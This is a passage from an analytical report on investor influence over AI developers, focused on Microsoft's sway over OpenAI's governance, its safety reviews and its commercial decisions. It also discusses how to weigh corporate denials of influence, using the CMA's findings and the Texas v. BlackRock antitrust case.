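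A newer model allows a rough comparison between shared ownership and other ways to slow down. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a delay gives safety research more time, and each developer decides how much safer a month's delay must make the world before it will accept one. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, a running total of risk. Three racing developers each demand a reduction of at least 0.083:

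- 0.0025 because they prefer to be paid sooner;
- 0.005 because each bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds;
- 0.075 because arriving first improves their chance of winning a commercial prize.

If the three followed a common rule that maximised their joint profit, 0.0025 would be enough. In Gan's main scenario, which is an illustration, not a forecast, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when the three race and 6% under the common rule.

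Gan's developers do not own shares in each other. If each of the three owned a fraction s of each of the others, the same algebra would make the required reduction

[0.0075 + 0.075(1 − s)] / (1 + 2s)

The prize counts for less because a developer takes it partly from companies it owns. The denominator grows because each developer now also cares about the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two. At 13.7%, the required reduction falls to about 0.057. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a probability of catastrophe of about 58%, which is a real improvement on 75% but still far above the 6% under a common rule.

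The actual stakes would have less effect than that because they run in one direction. Google owns part of Anthropic, but no public record shows Anthropic owning part of Google. If only one of Gan's three developers had a 13.7% stake in one other, its own requirement would fall to about 0.068 and the others would race as before. Gan found that when one developer slows down alone, risk falls only 27% to 30% as much as it would if the same restraint bound all three.

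The investments may also have made the race worse by paying for another competitor. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers and 75% with three. If Anthropic could not have stayed at the frontier without money from Amazon and Google, their investments could have added more risk than the shared ownership removed. This objection is weaker if other investors would have funded Anthropic instead, or if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. Gan's model can't account for that difference in care because it treats all developers as identical.

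Developers may race for reasons other than money. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that they also race to gain some control over how a powerful technology is first used, and suggests easing this pressure by making it easier for several parties to oversee one system. A stake that gives a developer no say in another company's decisions offers no such control, so it would not reassure a developer that distrusted the winner. Giving stakeholders a real say might reassure them, but it would also make it easier for the companies to collude, a danger the paper acknowledges.

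## Checking against conduct: Microsoft and OpenAI

An assessor can use an investor's rights, its motives and what it supplies to predict what it could make a developer do, and then test the prediction against past decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI are the best pair to start with, because the UK's CMA read many of their internal documents and a lawsuit has since made others public.

The assessor first lists decisions on which the holder and the investee disagreed. If Alder and Birch both wanted to launch a model on 1 March, the launch is no evidence of influence. For each disagreement, the assessor then finds out which company got its way and asks what would have happened if the holder had not intervened.

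Suppose Birch overruled Alder in seven disputes out of ten. Alder did not control Birch, but it still changed three decisions. The seven would also be weak evidence of Birch's independence if Alder hardly cared about them. A developer with few recorded disputes is not necessarily independent, because its managers may give way before anyone objects.

The table lists the main episodes between Microsoft and OpenAI, each graded by what it shows Microsoft could influence. Episodes graded "Neither" include those in which OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests.

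| Episode | Who got their way | Influence over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto over mergers, 2019 | No known use | Safety, as an unused power |
| Joint safety reviews, from 2021 | Unclear | Safety |
| Revenue target, 2022 | Microsoft | Commercial policy only |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Safety, through Microsoft's own product |
| Bing chatbot launch, February 2023 | Microsoft | Safety, through Microsoft's own product |
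| Date of the first ChatGPT subscription, 2023 | No real disagreement | Neither |
| Collaboration with a Microsoft competitor, 2023 | Probably Microsoft | Commercial policy only |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, August 2023 | OpenAI | Neither |
| Sam Altman's dismissal and return, November 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI's staff | Safety, indirectly |
| Computing power for a safety team, 2023–24 | No sign that Microsoft took part | Neither |
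| New investors, 2024 | OpenAI | Neither |
| Restructuring, 2025 | Both gave ground | Mostly commercial policy |

### What the CMA found

The CMA found in its March 2025 decision that Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI, although it had invested more than $13 billion in the company by 2025. Its vetoes were mostly the usual protections of a financial investor, and it could not appoint a director. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had entitled it to appoint one to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements left out that right.

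Microsoft had more influence in practice than its contracts suggest. Its executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's senior management, and the CMA found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

Computing power was probably Microsoft's strongest source of influence over OpenAI. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, while OpenAI's needs grew quickly. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use this to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It redacted most of the examples, but the published text mentions effects on OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds.

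Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. OpenAI evidently thought it should ask Microsoft. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product on OpenAI's ordinary developer interface instead. Microsoft probably stopped the project, but this is not certain because the published decision does not include Microsoft's answer.

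OpenAI also acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's own business customers, and in 2024 it raised money from new investors, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's funding. Two other deals are weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence. Microsoft seems to have been content with the one that put ChatGPT on Apple's devices, and OpenAI could join Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, only because Microsoft had waived some of its exclusive rights.

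Based on this mixed record, the CMA found in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. The CMA gave particular weight to a change made only six weeks earlier, when Microsoft loosened its exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing power. The finding therefore does not rule out that Microsoft came closer to control in 2023.

These findings all concern commercial policy, so they are weaker evidence about tests and capability thresholds than about release dates. But the CMA recorded that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue, which makes it less likely that Microsoft directed OpenAI's safety research.

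But a team that is free to choose its research can still lack the computing power to do it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. People who worked with the team have said it got far less, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald. Microsoft was OpenAI's sole supplier of computing power at the time, so it may have contributed to any shortage, but nothing on the public record connects it with how OpenAI divided the computing power it had.

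### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and gave it less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. The CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft.

Microsoft had much more say over the next four days. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff, according to court filings reviewed by the news site GeekWire. Microsoft estimated that hiring them all would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday night it announced that it had hired Altman. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and on Tuesday morning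 Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

The CMA opened its investigation because of these events, and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of them. Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board, and OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition themselves. But the CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

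It is hard to say what would have happened without Microsoft. Its offer made the employees' threat much more credible, because they could leave without losing their pay or their colleagues. But they probably had other options. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors, so he evidently thought they might. They also had a reason unrelated to Microsoft to want Altman back, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had paused a deal that would have let them sell shares. Microsoft most likely made his return faster and more probable, which fits the CMA's judgement.

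Microsoft also had some part in choosing the new directors. The CMA said Microsoft was consulted indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was not decisive. Exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft show how the consultation went. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accuses it of betraying its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

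On 21 November Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, whom GeekWire identified when the court released the names. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's links to Amazon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers too risky, but Summers joined the board. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who became a director later.

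GeekWire called the exchange something close to a "shadow veto". That may fairly describe what happened to Greene, but Microsoft itself suggested Gordon, and the objection to Summers failed. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. That is formally correct, but Altman was relying on Microsoft's support that week and would have been reluctant to press for someone its executives had just rejected.

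Nadella said he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a safety background, and Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem.

The old directors partly disagreed. Altman had told them in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Microsoft therefore helped reverse a decision by directors who had been checking on safety reviews, and two of them lost their seats. There is no evidence that this changed a particular test or release, but it changed who would oversee the next ones, so it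 counts as indirect influence over safety.

After the crisis, Microsoft pressed for a board observer seat and got one in December 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed the seat, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Competition authorities were investigating the partnership by then, which may have been another reason. By January 2025 the nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent, which would have made it harder for Microsoft to influence the board through one or two people.

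### The Deployment Safety Board

The committee whose approvals Altman had misreported appears to be the Deployment Safety Board, which gave Microsoft its most direct role in OpenAI's safety practice. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, according to a paper Microsoft wrote for the UK's AI safety summit (Microsoft, 2023). They jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. For the review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review before launching a product.

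So Microsoft helped decide when a model was capable enough to need extra scrutiny, which is a safety decision. This influence may well have been useful, since a second company's reviewers can catch what the first's miss. Microsoft does not explain in its account what happened if the two companies disagreed, or whether either could go ahead alone.

Evidence about individual reviews is mixed. The board had approved only one of the three changes to GPT-4, so it could evidently withhold approval. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told the New York Times that safety procedures like this one rarely seemed to slow anything down. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in a deposition for the Musk trial that Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to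 skip an internal safety board. That failure was OpenAI's and is not evidence about Microsoft.

The clearest dispute over safety was about a test in India. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine there in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

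The NZ Herald reported that Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this in 2024, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. That article relays a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had proceeded without clearance. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. The later reports support the main claim in Kokotajlo's second-hand account, but there is less support for his statement that the board did nothing afterwards.

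Without Microsoft, the users in India would almost certainly not have had access to GPT-4 in 2022, because OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could go ahead without persuading OpenAI to change a decision. An assessor who looked only for pressure on OpenAI's managers would miss this. The case still concerns safety, because OpenAI could not keep an unreviewed model away from the public.

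Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model the chatbot used. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of using the unreleased model. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* adds that the warning was about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. The chatbot did go on to produce some very strange ones.

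The Bing launch is weaker evidence than the India test, because Microsoft seems to have had approval for it. Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved the release. This is slightly odd, because Microsoft's 2023 paper dates the joint board's procedures to 2021, but perhaps the same group had changed its name. If the approval was real, OpenAI's staff warned Microsoft about a launch that a body including OpenAI had approved, so the dispute was partly within OpenAI.

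### Revenue targets and launch dates

Microsoft also pushed OpenAI to earn money. In 2022 the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Murati that GeekWire found in the court filings. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with corporate customers.

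The condition gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, though Murati heard of it from Altman, who had his own reasons to want the target met. Any investor considering $10 billion would probably have asked for revenue too. The target could have affected safety if OpenAI moved staff and computing power to products to meet it, but the filings do not show that OpenAI cut a safety team or a test to do so.

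Altman sometimes tried to please Microsoft without being asked. While negotiating an investment in February 2021, he wrote to its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The remark may be mostly salesmanship, but a chief executive who meant it would not need Nadella to tell him not to delay a launch.

The two chief executives discussed one launch date. In mid-January 2023 Nadella asked when ChatGPT would have a paid version. Altman hoped to have it ready by the end of the month, but asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella said sooner was best. After a short delay for legal reasons, the subscription went on sale on 1 February, about when Altman had planned. Nadella had no visible effect on the date, so the exchange does not show influence over safety or commercial policy.

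Altman's offer to give Nadella a say in timing does show how good Microsoft's access was, since Nadella had no seat on the board. Two months earlier, Toner and McCauley had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. As directors of the nonprofit, they had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not object to a launch they did not know about. If Altman had made Nadella the same offer about a model that was still in testing, Nadella could have shortened the tests with a text message.

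GeekWire's reports on the filings and the trial do not describe any message in which Microsoft asked OpenAI to shorten a test. This is mild evidence that Microsoft did not interfere in this way, because GeekWire examined more than 200 documents, many of which Musk's lawyers had chosen to make Microsoft look influential. The evidence is not stronger because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission, which gave the lawyers less reason to search for disputes about testing, and because executives can settle such disputes by telephone.

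### From the 2019 veto to the 2025 restructuring

One of Microsoft's early rights affected a safety promise in OpenAI's charter. The charter says that if a careful, safety-minded project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team and now runs Anthropic, made keeping this clause his top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's first investment. As the deal closed in 2019, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a project, according to Tech Brew.

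An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 supports Amodei's account, which readers might otherwise discount because he left to found a competitor. According to GeekWire, the memo gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

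Microsoft could have used its veto to stop OpenAI from merging with the other project, and it would have had a strong reason to object to a merger with Google. The veto would not have stopped OpenAI from halting its own work or sharing its research with that project. There is no sign that the question of a merger ever arose, so Microsoft apparently never used this power over safety.

Microsoft did benefit from its veto over OpenAI's structure. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to convert its for-profit subsidiary into a more conventional company. SoftBank had made an investment conditional on completing the change by the end of 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights", but also that its approval rights covered the conversion. Microsoft could therefore hold up both the conversion and SoftBank's investment.

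The companies closed the deal on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, diluted from 32.5%, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. The CMA had classed vetoes like Microsoft's as an ordinary protection for a financial investor, but Microsoft still gained a lot from its veto.

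Most of these terms are commercial, but one could matter for safety. OpenAI's board could previously end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. The board could have used that power to keep a very dangerous system out of Microsoft's products. Now an independent panel has to confirm the declaration, and Microsoft's rights run until 2032 whether or not AGI is declared. Microsoft presumably wanted the change to protect its investment, but the change also removed one of the few ways OpenAI's directors could have prevented a repeat of the India test.

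But the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, attached conditions that limit shareholders' influence over safety. On safety and security matters, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove those directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

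These conditions make it harder for Microsoft to influence a release through formal channels. If Nadella complained to the directors that a delay was hurting his business, the directors would have to disregard the complaint. Like Anthropic's trust, the conditions offer less protection against pressure on management, which the committee might never hear about. Toner and McCauley's experience with ChatGPT is a reason to ask how the committee gets its information. Delaying a model that Microsoft was waiting to sell would be a good test of the committee's independence.

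Microsoft's leverage has weakened further since the restructuring. Six days after it closed, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of infrastructure from Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership again in 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud, according to GeekWire. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are now reportedly capped at $38 billion in total. An assessor who relied on the CMA's account of the pressure Microsoft could apply by supplying computing would therefore overstate its hold over OpenAI today.

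Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI is larger than ever, although its share has shrunk. Lawyers at the trial cited a valuation above $850 billion, according to People Matters. At that price, even a 22% stake would be worth about $187 billion. Microsoft's stake was valued at $135 billion in October 2025. Microsoft also still has a licence to OpenAI's models. The most useful thing to check in the current agreement is whether that licence lets Microsoft put a model into its own products before OpenAI has finished testing it.

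## Deciding how far to believe a denial of influence

In December 2023, OpenAI told the UK's CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it. Ten months later, OpenAI gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. In almost every case, an assessor will meet a similar disclaimer, meaning a statement by a holder or an investee that a stake gives the holder no influence. How far to believe a disclaimer depends on exactly what it denies, who makes it, and what consequences that company would face if it were false.

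### What companies deny

Suppose a journalist asks whether Alder affects Birch's safety tests. Birch could reply that Alder has no vote, that Alder could not change a release date if it tried, that Alder has never tried, or that Birch's managers never consider what Alder wants. Influence is an ability, so only the claim that Alder could not change the date denies it outright. But Birch can't easily know whether that claim is true. Alder has never put pressure on Birch's managers, so they may honestly believe they would resist it and be wrong.

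In public, AI developers mostly deny having rights over the developers they invest in. Court filings in the US government's search case against Google showed that it owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or observer there, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. When the CMA began looking at Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in April 2024, Amazon said that it too had no director or observer there, and that Anthropic used several cloud providers. These statements are easy to check and appear to be true.

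They say little about dependence, however. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* reports that in the same search case Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups. Brown's statement needs discounting too. Anthropic wanted to prevent a forced sale, so it had reason to stress its need for Google, whereas in the CMA's 2024 inquiry it had reason to stress its independence. Both can be true, because losing an investor can hurt a company that never took orders from that investor. Still, it helps to collect what a company tells different audiences about the same investor and to give most weight to admissions that hurt its case.

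Anthropic told the CMA that its investors' "independent business interests" did not shape its commercial strategy. This comes closer than most companies have come to denying that managers act on guesses about what investors want. But it does not cover an investor's interest in Anthropic's own revenue, the interest that would make Google or Amazon want an early launch. It may also not cover safety testing, because a manager who shortened a test to please an investor might not think of the test as commercial strategy.

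Some reassuring statements deny very little. In its letter giving up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, Microsoft referred to its "limited role as an observer", as quoted in RCPmag's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024). Two months earlier, it had acknowledged to the CMA that it could materially influence OpenAI. These statements don't conflict, because the letter was about one seat and the acknowledgement was about the whole relationship. But anyone who read only the letter would have got the wrong impression of Microsoft's influence. When OpenAI announced new funding in February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that nothing in the announcement changed the terms between them. They did not say how much influence those terms gave Microsoft, and they rewrote the terms later that year.

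### Who makes the denial, and what a false one costs

An investor and the company it invests in know different things. Alder knows what its executives asked for and what its strategy papers contain about Birch, but only Birch's managers know whether they cancelled a delay to please Alder. Alder could deny in good faith that it had ever used its influence, even if Birch planned every launch around Alder's wishes. An assessor needs a statement from each company about what it knows firsthand. If both issue the same denial, the second adds little evidence, because partners' lawyers often agree on what to say.

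The penalties for a false denial also vary. Under the UK's Enterprise Act, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the CMA materially false information in a merger inquiry can go to prison for up to two years. This applies to voluntary submissions as well as answers to formal notices, though a formal notice also makes it hard for the company to leave a question unanswered. In the United States, lying under oath can bring up to five years in prison. Lying to a newspaper is not normally a crime, although a listed company that misleads its shareholders about something important can face lawsuits and fines.

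| Disclaimer | Audience | What it denies | Main penalty if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon has no director or observer at Anthropic | The press | A right | Small, unless it misled shareholders |
| Google has no votes, board seat or observer at Anthropic | US court | A right | Court sanctions; prison if sworn |
| Microsoft cannot materially influence OpenAI (OpenAI) | CMA, under formal notice | An ability | Prison or a fine |
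| Microsoft does not have de facto control of OpenAI (Microsoft) | CMA | An ability | Prison or a fine |
| Anthropic does not set strategy around its investors' other businesses | CMA, under formal notice | Acting on an investor's interests | Prison or a fine |

In April 2025, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden sought more answers by writing to Google and Anthropic, and to Microsoft and OpenAI, about computing resources, talent and intellectual property in their partnerships. They asked for replies by 21 April, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (2025). None of the four companies appears to have published a reply, but this is not evidence of influence, because companies often answer such letters privately. Replies would also have been weaker evidence than the CMA submissions,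 because the senators' list of topics did not include safety, and the federal law against false statements covers inquiries by congressional committees but probably not a letter from two individual senators.

Criminal penalties deter false statements of fact better than doubtful opinions. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust worked or had ever worked at Google. The CMA could have checked that against the trustees' CVs. "Microsoft cannot materially influence us" is a legal judgement, so a prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI did not believe it or did not care whether it was true. A specific denial is therefore more credible, such as a statement by Birch that nobody at Alder learned the launch date before the public did.

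### How OpenAI's account changed

The Microsoft and OpenAI case is the clearest test of such denials, because the CMA compared what the companies told it with their internal documents, and its published decision gives the dates of most of the submissions.

In December 2023, OpenAI denied both material influence and de facto control in response to a formal notice. It also claimed that it alone decided how to allocate its resources, including those for safety work.

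On 6 March 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI answered formal notices about "consent provisions" in their agreements, which seem to have given Microsoft a say in some of OpenAI's commercial activities. The CMA blacked out what they said about these provisions. It then wrote that their internal documents, "however", revealed "numerous instances" of something it also blacked out. The most natural reading is that the companies played the provisions down and the documents showed them having an effect. The one reasonably clear example fits this reading. OpenAI took a proposed collaboration with one of Microsoft's competitors to Microsoft first, and the collaboration did not go ahead. In another example, OpenAI decided in the second half of 2024 not to pursue something, but the published text does not include what it was or why.

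Microsoft acknowledged on 7 May 2024 that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, while still denying de facto control. The admission is believable mainly because the CMA's own evidence supported it. Companies rarely volunteer facts that harm them, so an admission is stronger evidence when it is harmful, and this one did Microsoft little harm. The CMA was too late to act on influence that dated from 2019, and if Microsoft had been influential all along, it was easier to argue that its control had not increased since. The CMA had reasoned in much the same way in February 2023, when it decided not to investigate after Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the companies' new agreement.

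The CMA's sources for OpenAI's initial position also include a briefing paper that OpenAI sent on 24 May 2024. It is unclear from the published text whether the paper repeated the whole denial. If it did, OpenAI was still denying an influence that Microsoft had admitted 17 days earlier.

OpenAI gave a very different account on 23 September 2024, describing Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs". In October it answered another formal notice with examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. The CMA blacked out the inputs and most of the examples, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were.

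By then OpenAI had a reason to complain. It was renegotiating its computing contract with Microsoft, and in mid-October both companies told the CMA about the looser terms that Microsoft would announce in January. OpenAI also wanted to restructure, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use this to gain more influence. Those talks were still going on in September 2025, when the two companies reached a tentative, non-binding agreement, according to Newsday. A regulator who thought Microsoft was too powerful would have been a useful ally for OpenAI in the talks. In December 2023, OpenAI presumably wanted the inquiry to end quickly, so both accounts suited its interests when it gave them.

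The reason to believe the later account is therefore that older documents support it, not that it replaced a denial. When the CMA concluded that Microsoft could use computing power to put pressure on OpenAI, it cited Microsoft papers from July and August 2023, which were not written to win a negotiation in 2024. The CMA accepted much of what OpenAI said, but still found that Microsoft fell short of control. It did not accuse either company of misleading it, and OpenAI may sincerely have had a narrower idea of "material influence" in 2023.

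The CMA did not rule on OpenAI's claim about safety resources, but it found that OpenAI chose its own models and research, which supports part of the claim. The claim deserves somewhat less trust because OpenAI made it alongside a denial that the CMA later rejected. It is also narrow, because Microsoft could still have affected how much computing power was available to divide.

### How far a denial should change an estimate

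A denial is evidence against influence only to the extent that an influenced company would be less likely to make it than an uninfluenced one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor has looked at Birch's contracts and dependence and thinks there is a 30% chance that Alder can influence Birch's release dates. Birch then denies it. In this example, 95% of uninfluenced companies would issue such a denial, and so would 80% of influenced ones.

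Imagine 1,000 companies like Birch, of which 300 are influenced and 700 are not. Of the influenced companies, 240 issue the denial, and so do 665 of the others. Influenced companies therefore issue 240 of the 905 denials, or 27%. Birch's denial lowers the estimated probability that it is influenced only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

Now suppose the assessor can have Birch's internal documents reviewed. Such a review would find signs of influence at 70% of influenced companies and would mistakenly report them at 5% of the rest. The table shows how many of the 1,000 companies would produce each kind of evidence.

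| Evidence | Influenced companies | Uninfluenced companies | Chance of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| No denial when asked | 60 | 35 | 63% |
| Review finds nothing | 90 | 665 | 12% |
| Denial, and review finds nothing | 72 | 632 | 10% |
| Review finds signs of influence | 210 | 35 | 86% |

A review that finds nothing lowers the estimate from 30% to 12% by itself, and adding the denial lowers it only a little further, to 10%. The table also shows that a missing denial can be more informative than a denial. If nearly every uninfluenced company would deny influence when asked, a company that refuses to looks suspicious. This inference holds only if the company normally answers such questions, since some lawyers advise their clients not to comment on anything.

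Penalties make a denial more informative if they deter influenced companies more than others. Suppose Birch must make a specific statement to a regulator and could be prosecuted if it is false. Perhaps only 40% of influenced companies would risk making the statement, while 90% of uninfluenced companies would make it, because a few are too cautious to sign anything. If Birch makes the statement, the estimated probability that it is influenced falls to 16%, so the statement is nearly as informative as the document review and much cheaper.

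In the CMA's similar inquiry into Google and Anthropic, Anthropic denied influence, and a document review then found no sign that it deferred to Google. That should considerably lower an assessor's estimate of Google's influence over Anthropic's commercial policy. But the reviewers were not looking for influence over safety. If such a review would detect influence over safety decisions only 20% of the time, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, finding nothing would lower the estimate of that influence from 30% to 27%, the same drop as from the denial alone.

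The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. For a company as dependent on its investor as OpenAI was in 2023, an assessor might reasonably start with a 70% probability of influence. A denial would lower that to 66%, and a review that found nothing would lower it to 42%, which is still too high to rule out influence.

### "Passive investors" in court: Texas v. BlackRock

An American court is examining a similar disclaimer, by investors who say they are passive, in a case about coal. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest fund managers, and two more states joined later. The three managers own shares in nine competing coal producers, and together they hold between about 25% and 34% of seven of them.

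The states argue that the managers used these shares to make the producers mine less coal, according to the summary in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). The managers joined investor groups that had promised to cut emissions, publicly asked companies for emissions targets, and then voted against directors or met executives to press for those targets. In one large coal region, the price rose 21.2% between 2019 and 2022, while these producers' output fell 18.2%. Privately held producers in the same region, in which the managers owned no shares, increased their output 6.1%.

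The managers deny this. At a hearing in June 2025, their lawyers argued that the firms had not tried to influence coal companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025). They also relied on the Clayton Act's exemption for shares bought solely for investment. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, supported them in a brief, *Texas v. Blackrock* (2025). It argued that it would be unprecedented to find a violation just because an investor owned and voted non-controlling shares in competing companies. The managers also disputed the figures, since the pandemic had cut energy demand in 2020 and output rose when measured from that year instead of 2019.

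On 1 August 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. The managers had described the exemption as clear protection for passive minority investors, but conceded at the hearing that an investor could lose it by using its shares in certain ways. The judge held that the exemption's phrase "by voting or otherwise" covers any use of the shares to reduce competition, which can include private meetings with executives. The judge also held that an investor can lose the exemption without seeking control.

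The ruling does not establish that anyone influenced a coal company, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the states' allegations were true. Even so, the judge called it "a close call" whether the states had adequately alleged an agreement among the managers. The judge left the dispute over the starting year for later. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) warns against reading too much into the decision and argues that the exemption still allows investors to promote many measures against climate risk.

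Vanguard settled in February 2026, paying $29.5 million and denying that it had acted unlawfully. It also accepted five years of passivity commitments, which are binding promises not to try to influence the companies it invests in. It may not nominate directors or threaten to sell shares to pressure a company, and it must give the states documents and witnesses for their case against the other two managers, BlackRock and State Street, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). In March, BlackRock and State Street asked the judge to cut the claims based on electricity purchases, arguing that those purchases were too far removed from coal (Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* lists the filings). The judge has since narrowed the case but let Iowa and Nebraska continue on behalf of their residents who buy electricity (Jarvis,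 *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the managers' denials are true.

The case still has some lessons for AI. A holder is not passive just because it says so or has no votes, since the words "or otherwise" can cover a conversation between chief executives. The states built much of their case on the managers' own public promises, and an assessor can likewise compare what a holder tells regulators about its influence with what it tells its shareholders and customers.

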